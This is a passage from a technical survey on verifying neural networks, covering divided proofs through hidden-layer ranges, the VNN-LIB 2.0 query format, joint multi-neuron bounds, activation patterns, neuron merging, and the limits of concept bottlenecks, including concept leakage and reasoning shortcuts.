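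The gain from refinement varied greatly between networks. Refinement raised the number of proofs from 3 to 20 on the base autoencoder and from 9 to 18 on the 18-block ResNet, but added none on the ResNets with 12 and 36 blocks. It tightened the ranges of about 91% of the neurons in the base autoencoder, by about 31%, but of only about 1% in the 36-block ResNet. The width of the interface may explain some of this. The autoencoder narrows to a single channel where its two halves meet, so 128 neurons are a larger share of that layer than of the 32 channels passed between ResNet blocks. But the deep autoencoder also has a narrow point, and CoVeNN ran out of time there on 15 of the 20 properties.

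CoVeNN's results also depended on which verifier it used. On the wide autoencoder, it proved 19 properties with NeuralSAT and none with αβ-CROWN. Duong and colleagues attribute this to the transposed convolutions that rebuild the image, which several of αβ-CROWN's optimisations do not support, and they acknowledge that they did not tune the tool as its developers would. On the ResNets, for which tuned settings existed, the number of properties proved with each verifier differed by at most one. This supports their explanation, though they did not test it by adding the missing support.

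### What the ranges assert

After a successful run, an engineer has a list of proved statements such as "n₂₁ lies between −4 and 4 whenever x₁ lies between −2 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 1". This is a contract for N₁ only in a narrow sense, because it holds for one region of inputs. A robustness property concerns one picture and small changes to it, so proving robustness for 20 pictures requires 20 separate lists.

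The property being proved also limits the list. The ranges are true regardless of what the network does afterwards, so a proof of a different property of the same picture could start from them. But CoVeNN stopped tightening them as soon as they were strong enough for the original property, so they may be too loose for the new one. Nobody can say what a neuron such as n₂₁ measures, or whether −4 to 4 is a reasonable range for it. By contrast, people who have never seen the proof can understand the guarantee of the server that grants a resource to one client at a time.

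Ranges like these record the result of a calculation and serve as an intermediate assertion. The sequential rule requires nothing more, which is why CoVeNN succeeds even if a trained network has no natural modules. The ranges aren't a stable interface, because a team that replaces N₁ has to check the new N₁ against them before it can reuse the proof of N₂. After retraining, the new N₁ would probably violate the old ranges, and N₂ would have changed as well.

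*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) tries to save effort across related proofs by carrying over conflicts from one query to the next. A conflict is a combination of neuron states that a verifier has already ruled out. Like the ranges, conflicts are facts found by a tool, and no person has assigned them a meaning.

### Other ways to divide the work

*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) translates verification into a problem for Ising solvers, machines that search for the lowest-energy arrangement of many two-valued units called spins. Deep networks need more spins than the machines have, so the paper proposes cutting the network once, computing ranges for the layers before the cut by ordinary bound propagation, and giving only the layers after the cut to the solver. The solver then looks for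 the hidden values within those ranges at which the correct category has the smallest lead over another category.

If that smallest lead is positive, the network is robust. A negative value is inconclusive, because the ranges include hidden values that never occur. The procedure corresponds to CoVeNN without refinement, and it loses the exactness of the full method for the same reason. A later cut leaves the solver fewer spins but lets the ranges loosen over more layers.

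Cutting a network between layers cannot help when one layer alone is too big. If the layer of 262,144 neurons in the example above fed another of the same width, a full coefficient table between them would take about 275 gigabytes, and no cut between layers makes that table smaller. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* instead borrows techniques for training large models, which spread each layer's parameters over several GPUs without splitting the proof. It measures how each technique trades accuracy for memory.

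Input splitting is another common way to divide a proof, and it needs no assertion about hidden neurons. The verifier divides the set of inputs into smaller regions and proves the property for each one separately. Smaller regions give narrower ranges throughout the network, which makes the bounds more precise. But each proof still involves the entire network, so input splitting doesn't help when the network is too large to fit in memory. It also suits networks with few inputs, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of inputs split. Halving each of five inputs once gives 32 regions, but a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving each of those gives 2³⁰⁷² regions.

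*Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example where the method does well, a neural network that controls a quadrotor drone, with 80 stability properties to prove. General-purpose tools repeat some preparation for every region, although the network never changes. The tool Scepter does this preparation once by generating code for the network, then reuses the code for every region. With the same splitting procedure and settings, the extra speed let Scepter prove properties that auto_LiRPA, a widely used library for computing bounds, left unproved.

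Splitting the inputs improves precision, whereas cutting between layers saves memory but loses precision. One could combine the two by cutting off an early piece of the network and splitting its inputs, but an image has too many inputs for this to help much.

### Writing hidden-layer assertions in a standard language

CoVeNN keeps its ranges inside its own program. To state such assertions themselves, people and other tools need a query language that can refer to hidden neurons. Most verifiers read queries in the VNN-LIB format, whose first version could refer only to the inputs and outputs of a single network. Version 2.0 lets queries refer to hidden neurons and to more than one network. Matthew Daggitt, one of its designers, announced its release on the *vnn-list* mailing list in December 2025, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory behind it.

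A VNN-LIB 2.0 query begins by declaring one or more networks and naming their inputs and outputs. It can also declare hidden nodes, each with a variable name, a shape and its label in the network's file. The rest of the query is assertions about these variables. One example declares a 28 by 28 pixel image, a hidden layer of 128 values and ten outputs, then constrains one number from each. The solver must decide whether some input satisfies all the assertions.

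This is enough to state the first premise of the sequential rule, that N₁(x) lies in A for every x in X. An engineer declares the layer at the cut as a hidden node and asks the solver for an input in X whose hidden values fall outside A. If the solver proves that none exists, the premise holds.

The second premise is less straightforward because it covers every h in A, including values that N₁ never produces. A declared hidden node takes only values that the network computes from some input, so a query about that node and the output tests whether any input leads to a hidden value in A and an output outside Y. If no input does, this result and the first premise still prove the property. But the query involves N₁ again, and a solver that loads the whole network to answer it loses the memory saving.

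To state the second premise exactly, the engineer has to save N₂ as a separate network with h as its input, which version 1.0 already allowed. But then the file being verified is no longer the file that runs in the product. Roy and colleagues make the same complaint about the common practice of merging several networks into one file before verification. With version 2.0, a query can declare several networks and assert how their variables relate, for example that an encoder's output equals a decoder's input. Two halves that are separate files in the product can therefore stay separate in the proof.

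A query can also state that two declared networks are the same, which is useful for comparing the outputs for two different inputs. Or it can state that they have the same structure but different weights, as with a network before and after retraining. A solver may then carry bounds over from one copy to the other, which Roy and colleagues expect to make verification much faster. They do not require hidden nodes to match, since two networks with the same structure may label their inner values differently.

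VNN-LIB 2.0 lets people write down and share assertions about a network's hidden nodes. By design, a declaration normally ignores a network's internals, so a query still works after someone re-exports the network with different labels. But an assertion about a hidden node depends on a label, so it may stop working after such an export even if every weight is unchanged, and it no longer applies once the layer it describes is gone.

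Version 2.0 also makes explicit that many verifiers reason about real numbers, while the network runs with rounded ones. This gap affects divided proofs as much as proofs about whole networks. If a query declares its variables as "real", the solver may ignore rounding, and the result may be unsound. In a divided proof, rounding could push a hidden value slightly outside the range proved for it, so a careful proof would widen the ranges a little at every cut.

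Solvers do not have to support all of this. The standard lets a tool report which features it accepts, so a developer can adopt the new format and still decline queries with hidden nodes or several networks. Roy and colleagues say that the teams behind several leading solvers have committed to the standard and that the 2026 competition would include benchmarks in it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists VNN-LIB as the competition's specification format.

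## What can be specified about hidden neurons beyond their ranges?

The earlier network has h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and y = h₁ + h₂, with inputs between −1 and 1. The exact range of each hidden neuron, 0 to 2, was too weak to prove that y ≤ 3. The proof was missing a constraint on both neurons together, h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2.

### Joint bounds on small groups of neurons

On a graph with axes h₁ and h₂, the two ranges form a square with corners at (0, 0) and (2, 2). The joint bound h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 cuts the square along a diagonal and removes the half that contains (2, 2). The remaining triangle is exactly the set of pairs of values the two neurons can take.

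Most verifiers bound each neuron with a linear function of its input, which is tighter than a fixed range but still treats neurons separately. If a neuron's sum z lies between −2 and 2, then ReLU(z) ≤ 1 + z/2, because the line 1 + z/2 never falls below the ReLU curve in that interval. Applying this bound to each neuron separately gives y ≤ 2 + x₁, which is at most 3. The joint bound h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 + x₁ gives the true maximum of 2. The same four sign cases as before prove the joint bound, because their totals (2x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 0) are all at most 1 + x₁.

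The case analysis involves only these two neurons and produces one inequality that the rest of the proof can use without splitting again. An exact verifier that splits on the same neurons has to analyze every later layer separately for each of the four cases.

The tool PRIMA (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) automates this calculation for larger groups and for other activation functions. It chooses overlapping groups of neurons within a layer and bounds each group's sums with a few linear inequalities. It then divides the resulting region by the sign of each sum, so that every ReLU is linear in every piece, and encloses all the pieces in one convex set. The inequalities that describe this set go into a linear program, an optimisation problem that standard solvers handle well.

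The cost rises quickly with the size of the group:

| Neurons per group | Sign combinations | Inequalities on the sums | Possible groups in a layer of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4,950 |
| 3 | 8 | 26 | 161,700 |
| 4 | 16 | 80 | 3,921,225 |

Computing the tightest convex set for one group of four ReLU neurons takes several minutes. PRIMA computes a slightly larger but still sound set in under 50 milliseconds. Müller and colleagues still used groups of three in all their experiments, and only some of the possible groups, because they found that many small groups worked best.

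PRIMA and an earlier tool, kPoly, both analyze ReLU neurons in groups, while DeepPoly bounds one neuron at a time. All three were tested on a classifier of handwritten digits with 510 neurons, where the task was to prove local robustness for 1,000 pictures, of which at most 842 could be robust. DeepPoly succeeded on about 16% of the pictures, kPoly on 441, and PRIMA on 510 in about half of kPoly's time. PRIMA was also compared with β-CROWN, the case-splitting method behind αβ-CROWN. On one network, PRIMA proved robustness for 57 of 100 pictures and β-CROWN for 43, but on another, PRIMA proved 43 and β-CROWN 46.

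Joint bounds also helped on a steering network with about 107,000 neurons. When every pixel could change by up to 2/255 of its full scale, they narrowed the average range of possible steering angles from 19.6 to 16.5 degrees.

### Joint bounds for only a few neurons

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute joint bounds for only two or three neurons at a time and separate bounds for the rest. They choose the neurons by adapting a rule that verifiers use to decide which neuron to split into cases. They score each neuron whose weighted sum could be positive or negative by how loose the output's bounds remain, then take the highest-scoring neurons from the layer with the highest total score.

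They then bound combinations of the chosen neurons with coefficients of −1, 0 or 1, at least two of them nonzero. Two neurons have 4 such combinations, three have 20 and four have 72, so they stop at three. For each combination, the method finds a bound in every sign case and keeps the loosest, so the result holds in all cases.

In one worked example, the property to prove is that the output is never negative. Bounding each neuron separately gives a lower bound of −0.15 on the output, which is slightly too weak. Bounding two neurons jointly raises it to 0.1, which proves the property.

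Shmuel and Katz added the method to Marabou, an exact verifier, and tested it on 344 robustness queries for six networks that classify digits and have 280 to 800 neurons. Each query had a time limit of 3 hours and 55 minutes. Marabou solved 202 queries alone and 301 with joint bounds for a few neurons, but it solved only 94 with joint bounds for nearly all neurons, because computing so many bounds used up the time.

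Results varied between networks. On one with eight layers of 100 neurons, the selective method solved 98 of 100 queries, plain Marabou solved 33 and the exhaustive version solved none. On a network that multiplies neurons together, the exhaustive version solved all 36 queries and the selective one solved 29. Many easy queries also took longer with joint bounds than without. The experiment supports choosing neurons selectively within Marabou, but it does not show that the method beats other tools, because the exhaustive version is Shmuel and Katz's own and they leave a comparison with PRIMA to future work.

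These tools use joint bounds without splitting the network or the proof. PRIMA's linear program contains every layer, and Marabou still searches the whole network after the bounds are added. A bound that involves only hidden values could also split the proof. In the example, a verifier could prove h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 for N₁ with an ordinary query and assume it for N₂, where this one inequality would be enough to prove y ≤ 3. CoVeNN passes only ranges, but the sequential rule would allow it to pass such inequalities too. As with any relation between hidden neurons, the difficulty is finding the useful ones.

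### Which neurons are on

A ReLU neuron is off when its value is 0 and on when its value is positive. An activation pattern fixes some neurons as on or off and leaves the others free. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Gopinath, Converse and colleagues look for patterns that guarantee a certain output.

Their running example has two hidden layers of two neurons:

- a₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and a₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
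- b₁ = ReLU(0.5a₁ − 0.2a₂) and b₂ = ReLU(−0.5a₁ + 0.1a₂)

The scores for the two classes are y₁ = b₁ − b₂ and y₂ = b₂ − b₁. If b₁ is on and b₂ is off, then y₁ is positive and y₂ is negative, so the network chooses class 1 for every input that produces this pattern.

They infer patterns in two ways. The first starts from a single input, such as (1, −1), and records the state of every neuron. Here a₁ and b₁ are on, and a₂ and b₂ are off. With all states fixed, the network is a linear function, so checking the output is easy. The algorithm then removes the constraints on neurons' states, starting from the last layer, and uses a verifier to check each time whether the output is still guaranteed. In the example it can remove the constraints on b₁ and b₂, because a₁ on and a₂ off already force b₁ on and b₂ off. The remaining pattern is equivalent to the input condition x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0,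 which is a wedge on a graph. In a large network, such a condition may cover very few inputs.

The other method finds patterns in a single hidden layer from data. The algorithm runs many inputs through the network, records which neurons in the layer are on, and trains a decision tree to predict the network's answer from those states. Each path through the tree is a candidate pattern. The algorithm discards candidates that the data contradict and gives the rest to a verifier. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the algorithm fixes the states of more neurons and tries again.

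A proved pattern can serve as an intermediate assertion. To show that every input in a region A leads to an output in B, the verifier proves that A leads to the pattern and that the pattern leads to B. The second proof doesn't depend on A, so an engineer can reuse it for other input regions with the same required output.

Gopinath and colleagues tried this on one ACAS Xu network, using 384,221 inputs to learn the patterns and the early verifier Reluplex to check them. One property requires the advisory "clear of conflict" for a region of distant intruders. The best pattern in the fifth hidden layer covered all 195 recorded inputs in that region, but they had to fix 48 of the layer's 50 neurons before it guaranteed the advisory. Proving that the region led to the pattern took 2 minutes and proving that the pattern led to the advisory took 5, compared with 31 minutes to check the property directly.

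For two harder properties, no single pattern covered the region. The best covered 5,276 of 7,618 recorded inputs for one property and 256 of 441 for the other. The inputs were therefore divided into many small regions, which were checked in parallel. The longest single check took 2 hours 10 minutes for a property on which Reluplex had timed out after 12 hours, and 1 hour 30 minutes for one that had taken Reluplex 5 hours. Because these two proofs also rely on input splitting and parallel computing, only the 7-minute proof shows how much time a hidden-layer pattern saves by itself.

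A pattern is still a coarse kind of range, since it confines a neuron either to 0 or to all positive numbers. Its advantage over the ranges in a CoVeNN proof is that it doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale of a ReLU neuron, because rescaling changes the neuron's range but not whether it is on. It does still depend on the order of the neurons, which is also arbitrary. A pattern that fixes 48 of 50 neurons is also too long to be a good assumption, and it has no obvious meaning to a person.

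Some of the resulting input conditions were meaningful. For example, with the distance and both angles fixed at particular values, the advisory was "clear of conflict" regardless of the two aircraft's speeds. Specialists in the system confirmed that this was valid and new to them.

Patterns split the proof in two. The first half, proving that A leads to the pattern, requires only the layers up to the pattern. But Gopinath and colleagues define the second half over the network's inputs, so it formally involves every layer, as in a VNN-LIB query that refers to a hidden node.

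### Verifying only the last layers of a driving network

A network that reads camera images poses a different problem, because nobody can write its requirements as conditions on pixels. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies an Audi network that takes an image of the road and outputs the next point for the car to drive to, and its orientation. One desired property is that the network's output never steers the car far to the left when the road bends to the right. People can recognise a bend in an image but can't describe it as a set of pixel values.

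Cheng and colleagues therefore trained a detector on human-labelled images. The detector is a small extra network that reads the values of a late hidden layer and outputs 1 if the road bends to the right. The driving network does not change, whereas designers of a concept bottleneck train one of the network's layers to represent such concepts.

The verifier then analyses only the detector and the layers after the point where the detector is attached. It looks for hidden values h for which the detector outputs 1 and the network suggests far left. Every image produces some h, so if the verifier finds none, no image can make the detector output 1 while the network suggests far left.

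The argument is sound if h can be any list of numbers, but the verifier would then probably find a bad h that no image produces. Cheng and colleagues considered two ways to get a smaller set. Bound propagation from all possible pixel values gives a set that contains every h that an image can produce, but it also covers images of pure noise and may be too large for the proof to succeed. Running the training images through the network and recording each neuron's smallest and largest values gives a much smaller set, but a new image might produce an h outside it.

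To cover that risk, a monitor checks while the car drives whether the hidden values for each image lie inside the recorded set, and raises a warning if they don't. In terms of the sequential rule, Cheng and colleagues prove the premise about N₂ in advance and replace the proof about N₁ with a check on every image. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold for images that trigger a warning.

Recorded ranges alone were often too loose, so in some cases Cheng and colleagues also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons in the layer, which bounds the two neurons jointly. Using only neighbours reduces the number of pairs, from ten to four in a layer of five neurons. Neighbours have no special relation in a layer whose order is arbitrary, but common software can compute their differences in one fast operation, which makes them practical to monitor.

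The proof covers every image whose hidden values lie in the recorded set. If the detector outputs 1 for such an image, the network does not suggest far left. This part involves no probability. The relation between the detector's output and the actual road is statistical, because the detector can be wrong. If it outputs 1 on a straight road, the proof merely covers more than it needs to, but if it outputs 0 on a right-hand bend, the proof does not cover that image.

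Cheng and colleagues define γ as the probability, over all images, that an image shows a bend and the detector misses it. They state the guarantee with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network behaves safely on the training images that the detector misses. If 10% of images show a right-hand bend and the detector misses 2% of those, γ is 0.2%. The guarantee then holds for 99.8% of all images but for only 98% of the images with a bend, which are the ones that matter. Cheng and colleagues report no value for γ.

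The monitor does not check whether the detector is correct. An unusual image can produce ordinary hidden values, and the monitor then gives no warning. Nobody knows how often the detector is wrong on such images. The images came from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany, with different lanes and weather.

Under these assumptions, they proved that the network never suggests far left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on, and they suspect the network is at fault. For some properties they could not build an accurate detector. A detector for vehicles in adjacent lanes did barely better than chance, perhaps because the late layers had already discarded information that the output does not need. Cutting the network at a later layer makes the proof smaller but leaves fewer facts about the scene that a detector could recover.

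This method separates the network more completely than any other in this section, since the verifier never analyzes the early layers. Its practical value depends on how often the monitor warns during ordinary driving, which Cheng and colleagues do not report. Recording a larger set would reduce the warnings but make the proof harder.

### Merging similar neurons

Another approach replaces the network N with a smaller network N′. In the method that Yizhak Elboher, Justin Gottschlich and Guy Katz published in 2020, the single output of N′ is never lower than that of N on the same input. If the output of N′ never exceeds a limit, neither does the output of N.

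For example, let x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, let h₁ = ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and let y = h₁ + 2h₂. Increasing either neuron increases y, so the method can merge them. The merged neuron takes the larger of each pair of incoming weights, so h = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂). Its outgoing weight is the sum of the original two, so y′ = 3h. Because x₁ and x₂ are never negative, h is at least as large as h₁ and h₂, so y′ ≥ y. When the method merges neurons whose increase lowers the output, it takes the smaller incoming weights instead. It never merges a neuron that raises the output with one that lowers it.

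The true maximum of y is 5, while y′ can reach 9, so verifying the smaller network proves y ≤ 10 but not y ≤ 6. For y ≤ 6, the verifier finds the counterexample x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where y′ = 9. The original network gives y = 5 on this input, so the counterexample is spurious. The method then splits a merged neuron and tries again, continuing if necessary until it has restored the original network. Checking the counterexample is quick because it is an ordinary input, not a hidden value.

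Each new attempt starts from scratch, which wastes work. Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022), in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, carry facts over from one attempt to the next. Suppose the verifier has shown that N′ has no violation when a merged neuron is on. After splitting that neuron in two, it can skip the case in which both new neurons are on. If a violation occurred in that case, the merged neuron would also be on and the output of N′ would be at least as high, so N′ would have a violation too. The shortcut is valid only if the verifier has made matching case splits elsewhere in the two networks.

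They tested this on 1,080 queries for the ACAS Xu networks, with a two-hour limit for each. Carrying facts over reduced timeouts from 125 to 102. It was faster on 188 queries and slower on 119, partly because the bookkeeping took nearly 10% of the running time. The baseline was merging alone, so the test doesn't show how either method compares with verifying the original network directly. Elboher and colleagues warn that poor choices of what to merge or split can make the sequence slower than the original query.

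With merging, the verifier analyses one complete, smaller network each time, so neither the network nor the proof is divided. Like assume-guarantee reasoning, merging replaces something complicated with something simpler that is safe to use in its place. But it groups neurons only by whether they push the output up or down, and a merged neuron need not have a role that a person could name.

### One module per class

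In *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, Rangeet Pan and Hridesh Rajan split a trained classifier into modules that each recognise one class. Developers can reuse a module in another classifier or replace it without retraining the rest. Each module has a purpose that is easy to state, but Pan and Rajan judge the modules by their accuracy on test data and do not prove anything about them.

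The split would also do little to help a verifier, because a classifier's answer depends on comparing the modules' scores for the same input. Suppose small changes to a picture of a cat move the cat module's score between 4 and 8 and the dog module's score between 1 and 5. Because these ranges overlap, separate proofs about the two modules cannot show that the answer is always "cat", even if the cat score is always 3 higher. To show this, a verifier has to analyse both modules on the same input, which means recombining that part of the classifier.

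## Do concept bottlenecks and symbolic layers make a boundary that proofs can use?

A designer can build a meaningful interface into a network instead of searching for one after training. The designer decides what the numbers at the cut should mean, then trains the network to compute them.

### A layer with names

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues train networks of the form f(g(x)). The concept predictor g turns an input x, such as a photograph, into k numbers, one for each concept that people have chosen and named. The answer layer f computes the answer from those k numbers alone. To turn an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck, they resize one of its layers to k neurons and add a training penalty when a neuron's output differs from the human label for its concept.

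They compare three ways of training. The independent method trains f on the human concept labels. The sequential method trains g first and then trains f on g's outputs. The joint method trains both at once, so errors in the answer can also change the concepts. The first task was to identify 200 bird species in photographs through 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour. The independent and sequential versions chose the wrong species about 24% of the time, the joint version 19.9% and an ordinary network 17.5%. The second task was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays through ten concepts, such as bone spurs. There, the sequential and joint versions were slightly more accurate than the ordinary network.

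A concept bottleneck removes several obstacles that an ordinary hidden layer presents. Its interface is narrow, people can state what each number is meant to represent, and the order of the concepts stays the same when the network is retrained.

### A rule for stopping a car

Suppose a car's network has three concepts: c₁ for a red light, c₂ for a green light and c₃ for a pedestrian. The answer layer computes s = 2c₁ − c₂ + 2c₃, and the car stops if s is above 0.5. The car must stop whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian.

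If each concept is either 0 or 1, there are only eight combinations to check. Six of them contain a red light or a pedestrian, and the smallest s among those is 1, so f meets the requirement exactly.

Most concept bottlenecks use soft values between 0 and 1 that express confidence, so the contract for f needs a threshold. If the threshold for a red light is 0.5, f violates the contract, because c₁ = 0.5, c₂ = 1 and c₃ = 0 give s = 0 and the car drives on. If the threshold is 0.8, s is at least 0.6 and the contract holds. A verifier can check such contracts easily when f is small. In the bird network, f is a single linear layer, so the signs of its weights determine which combination of attributes is the worst case, without the need to try all 2¹¹² of them.

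This proves that the car stops whenever g outputs at least 0.8 for a red light or a pedestrian. To prove that the car stops for actual pedestrians, we also need a guarantee that g outputs at least 0.8 for "pedestrian" on every image that shows one. Nobody can write that set of images as conditions on pixels. Cheng and colleagues had the same difficulty with bends in the road.

Koh and colleagues estimate g's accuracy on held-out images. In the bird task, with independent or sequential training, g got the average attribute wrong 3.4% of the time, which is almost four of the 112 attributes per photograph. The labels are also assigned by species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every photograph of a crow is labeled "black wings", even if the wings are hidden. A guarantee about this concept would therefore partly be a guarantee about species.

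### When the answer layer is a set of rules

A neuro-symbolic system replaces f with a hand-written program or set of logical rules. The rules need no training, and people can read them. But g usually outputs probabilities, and combining many of them through the rules can take a lot of computation.

Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, give an example with two networks that receive the same dashboard-camera image. One detects red lights and cars in front, and the other chooses between braking and accelerating. The rules require the car to brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and to do exactly one of the two actions. The probability that the rules hold is

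p(brake) + p(accelerate) × (1 − p(red light)) × (1 − p(car in front)).

With probabilities of 0.7, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, in that order, the result is 0.724. A tool can compile the rules once into an arithmetic circuit, a fixed sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications that computes this formula for any image.

To prove robustness, Manginas and colleagues check whether the probability stays above 0.5 when every pixel changes by up to ε. An exact answer for the circuit may require trying both ends of every concept's range, or 2ⁿ combinations for n concepts. They avoid this by attaching the circuit to the networks as extra layers and using auto_LiRPA to pass ranges through the whole system.

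One experiment on adding handwritten digits compared a method that passes ranges through both the network and the symbolic part with a hybrid method that passes ranges through the network only and then solves the symbolic part exactly. At ε = 0.001, both methods proved 90.6% of the two-digit cases robust. For five digits, the hybrid method proved 78.3% and the faster one 76.7%. At ε = 0.01, the hybrid method could not finish a single case with five or six digits in 72 hours. Exact reasoning about the rules therefore gained little precision and took far more computing time.

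Ranges also lose relations between concepts, as they do between hidden neurons. Suppose p(brake) lies between 0.45 and 0.9, p(accelerate) between 0.1 and 0.55, p(red light) is at most 0.4 and p(car in front) is at most 0.2. Taking the worst end of each range gives 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.498, so the proof fails. But the two actions' probabilities always add up to 1, so p(accelerate) is 0.55 when p(brake) is 0.45, and the true minimum is 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.714. An exact solver given only the ranges would fail too.

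Manginas and colleagues also tested the driving system on real video, with two six-layer networks. They proved 96.8% of the test frames robust at ε = 0.00001, 82.6% at 0.0001, 6.2% at 0.0005 and none at 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the smallest brightness change an ordinary image file can record is about 0.004, four times the largest of these ε values.

The robustness proof also relies on the system's own detector to define "red light". If the detector misses a red light and the car accelerates, the formula gives a high probability that the rules hold, and a verifier may well prove that result robust. The proof shows that the two networks agree in a certain way, but showing that the detector is right would take a separate argument.

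*DPNL* (2026) speeds up the symbolic calculation for a single input. Its algorithm works through the possible concept values step by step and tracks how much probability is still unresolved, so it can stop at any time with certified lower and upper bounds on the answer's probability. Those bounds also take the network's concept predictions as given.

### Concept leakage

Concept leakage occurs when concept values carry information beyond what their names describe and the answer layer uses it. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrate an extreme case in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. The task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so the true concept labels were the same for every picture and could not help. They trained g without reference to the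 task, then trained f on its outputs. The network reached 69% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

The extra accuracy came from the soft values. A concept value such as "four" depends on how far a picture lies from the dividing line between fours and everything else, so it also reflects other differences between pictures. In this network, the "four" value had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction of variation among the pictures, and that direction alone predicted whether the digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

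Leakage can make a contract stated in terms of the concepts useless, even though it doesn't invalidate proofs about f. Suppose the contract assumes that both concept values are below 0.5, meaning "not a four and not a five", and every picture satisfies this assumption. Since f does better than a constant guess, it must answer "odd" for some values in that range and "even" for others, so the contract can't guarantee either answer. A stronger contract would have to distinguish, say, 0.02 from 0.07, a difference that no named concept describes.

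Leakage can also hide a missing concept. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. The true labels of two concepts allow an AUC of at most 0.875, because when one quantity is positive and the other is not, the third decides the answer. The bottleneck network reached 0.999, so its two concept values must have carried information about the third quantity. Any contract written in terms of the two named concepts would leave that information out.

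Mahinpei and colleagues found that several natural remedies fail:

- Training g before f did not help, as the odd-or-even network shows.
- They added an unlabelled neuron for the missing concept, but it did not reliably learn that concept and sometimes carried information about the other two.
- Removing correlations between the concept values left other kinds of dependence. In a test with three concepts, they could still predict each concept from the values meant for the others.
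- Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 closes off the soft values, but even a modest number of meaningless random yes-or-no concepts captured more about the pictures than they expected.

They suggest penalising shared information between concepts during training and involving experts in choosing the concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives a more general reason for the problem. Training a value to predict a concept does not prevent it from encoding other things.

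Rounding is still the most useful of these remedies for a proof, because it leaves f with a finite list of possible inputs, as in the car example, and a verifier can check every one. It may reduce accuracy, since a network that relied on leaked information can no longer use it.

*Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) links each concept to a region of a medical image, so a user can see whether the network is using the right evidence. "Verifiable" here means a person can inspect individual predictions. Inspection may catch a concept that responds to the wrong part of the image, but it proves nothing about uninspected images.

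### Reasoning shortcuts

Labelling concepts takes a lot of work, so many neuro-symbolic systems are trained only on the final answers and rely on the rules to give the concepts their intended meanings. A reasoning shortcut occurs when the network gives the right answers but its concepts don't have those meanings.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a car that must stop for red lights and pedestrians. A network that labels every pedestrian as a red light always stops correctly. But if engineers reuse its concepts in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will then drive on when there are pedestrians on the road.

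When each image has definite true concepts, Marconato and colleagues count such solutions by counting the ways to relabel the true concept combinations while keeping every answer in the training data correct. Suppose the training data for the car contain all eight combinations of red light, green light and pedestrian. Six combinations mean "stop" and two mean "go". A network could replace each stop combination with any of the six and each go combination with either of the two. That gives 6⁶ × 2² = 186,624 ways to answer perfectly, only one of which is intended.

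Restricting the design of g reduces this number. If a separate detector computes each concept from its own part of the scene, a pedestrian can no longer change the value for "red light". Only four solutions remain. All four get red lights and pedestrians right. They differ on green lights, which the rule never uses, so training on this rule cannot determine the meaning of "green light".

Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic system to add two handwritten digits, using every possible pair of digits. They kept 30 nearly perfect networks of each kind, and 83% to 100% of them had learned a shortcut. When they forced the networks to process each digit separately, none learned one.

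Separate processing was not enough when the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network can then confuse even and odd digits and still get the sums right, since 4 + 8 equals 3 + 9. The table below gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 100 and penalise both missed and false detections. The last two columns show results with three remedies applied together: labels for some of the concepts, a penalty for reconstructing the picture poorly, and a penalty for using some concepts more often than others.

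| System | Sums, no remedy | Digits, no remedy | Sums, all remedies | Digits, all remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 | 95.4 | 96.2 |
| Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 | 47.2 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 | 98.1 | 98.5 |

Without remedies, Semantic Loss got nearly every sum right while misreading nearly every digit. None of the remedies worked reliably by itself. In another experiment, training on both the sum and the product of the digits raised the digit scores of all three systems to at least 98, because far fewer wrong readings of the digits satisfy both rules. This approach requires a second task that depends on the same concepts.

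On real driving scenes with 21 concepts, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the actions and only 39.4 on the concepts. Concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. DeepProbLog guarantees that its actions comply with the safety rules, given the concepts it outputs. This guarantee holds even when the concepts are mostly wrong, so the proof alone doesn't show whether they are correct.

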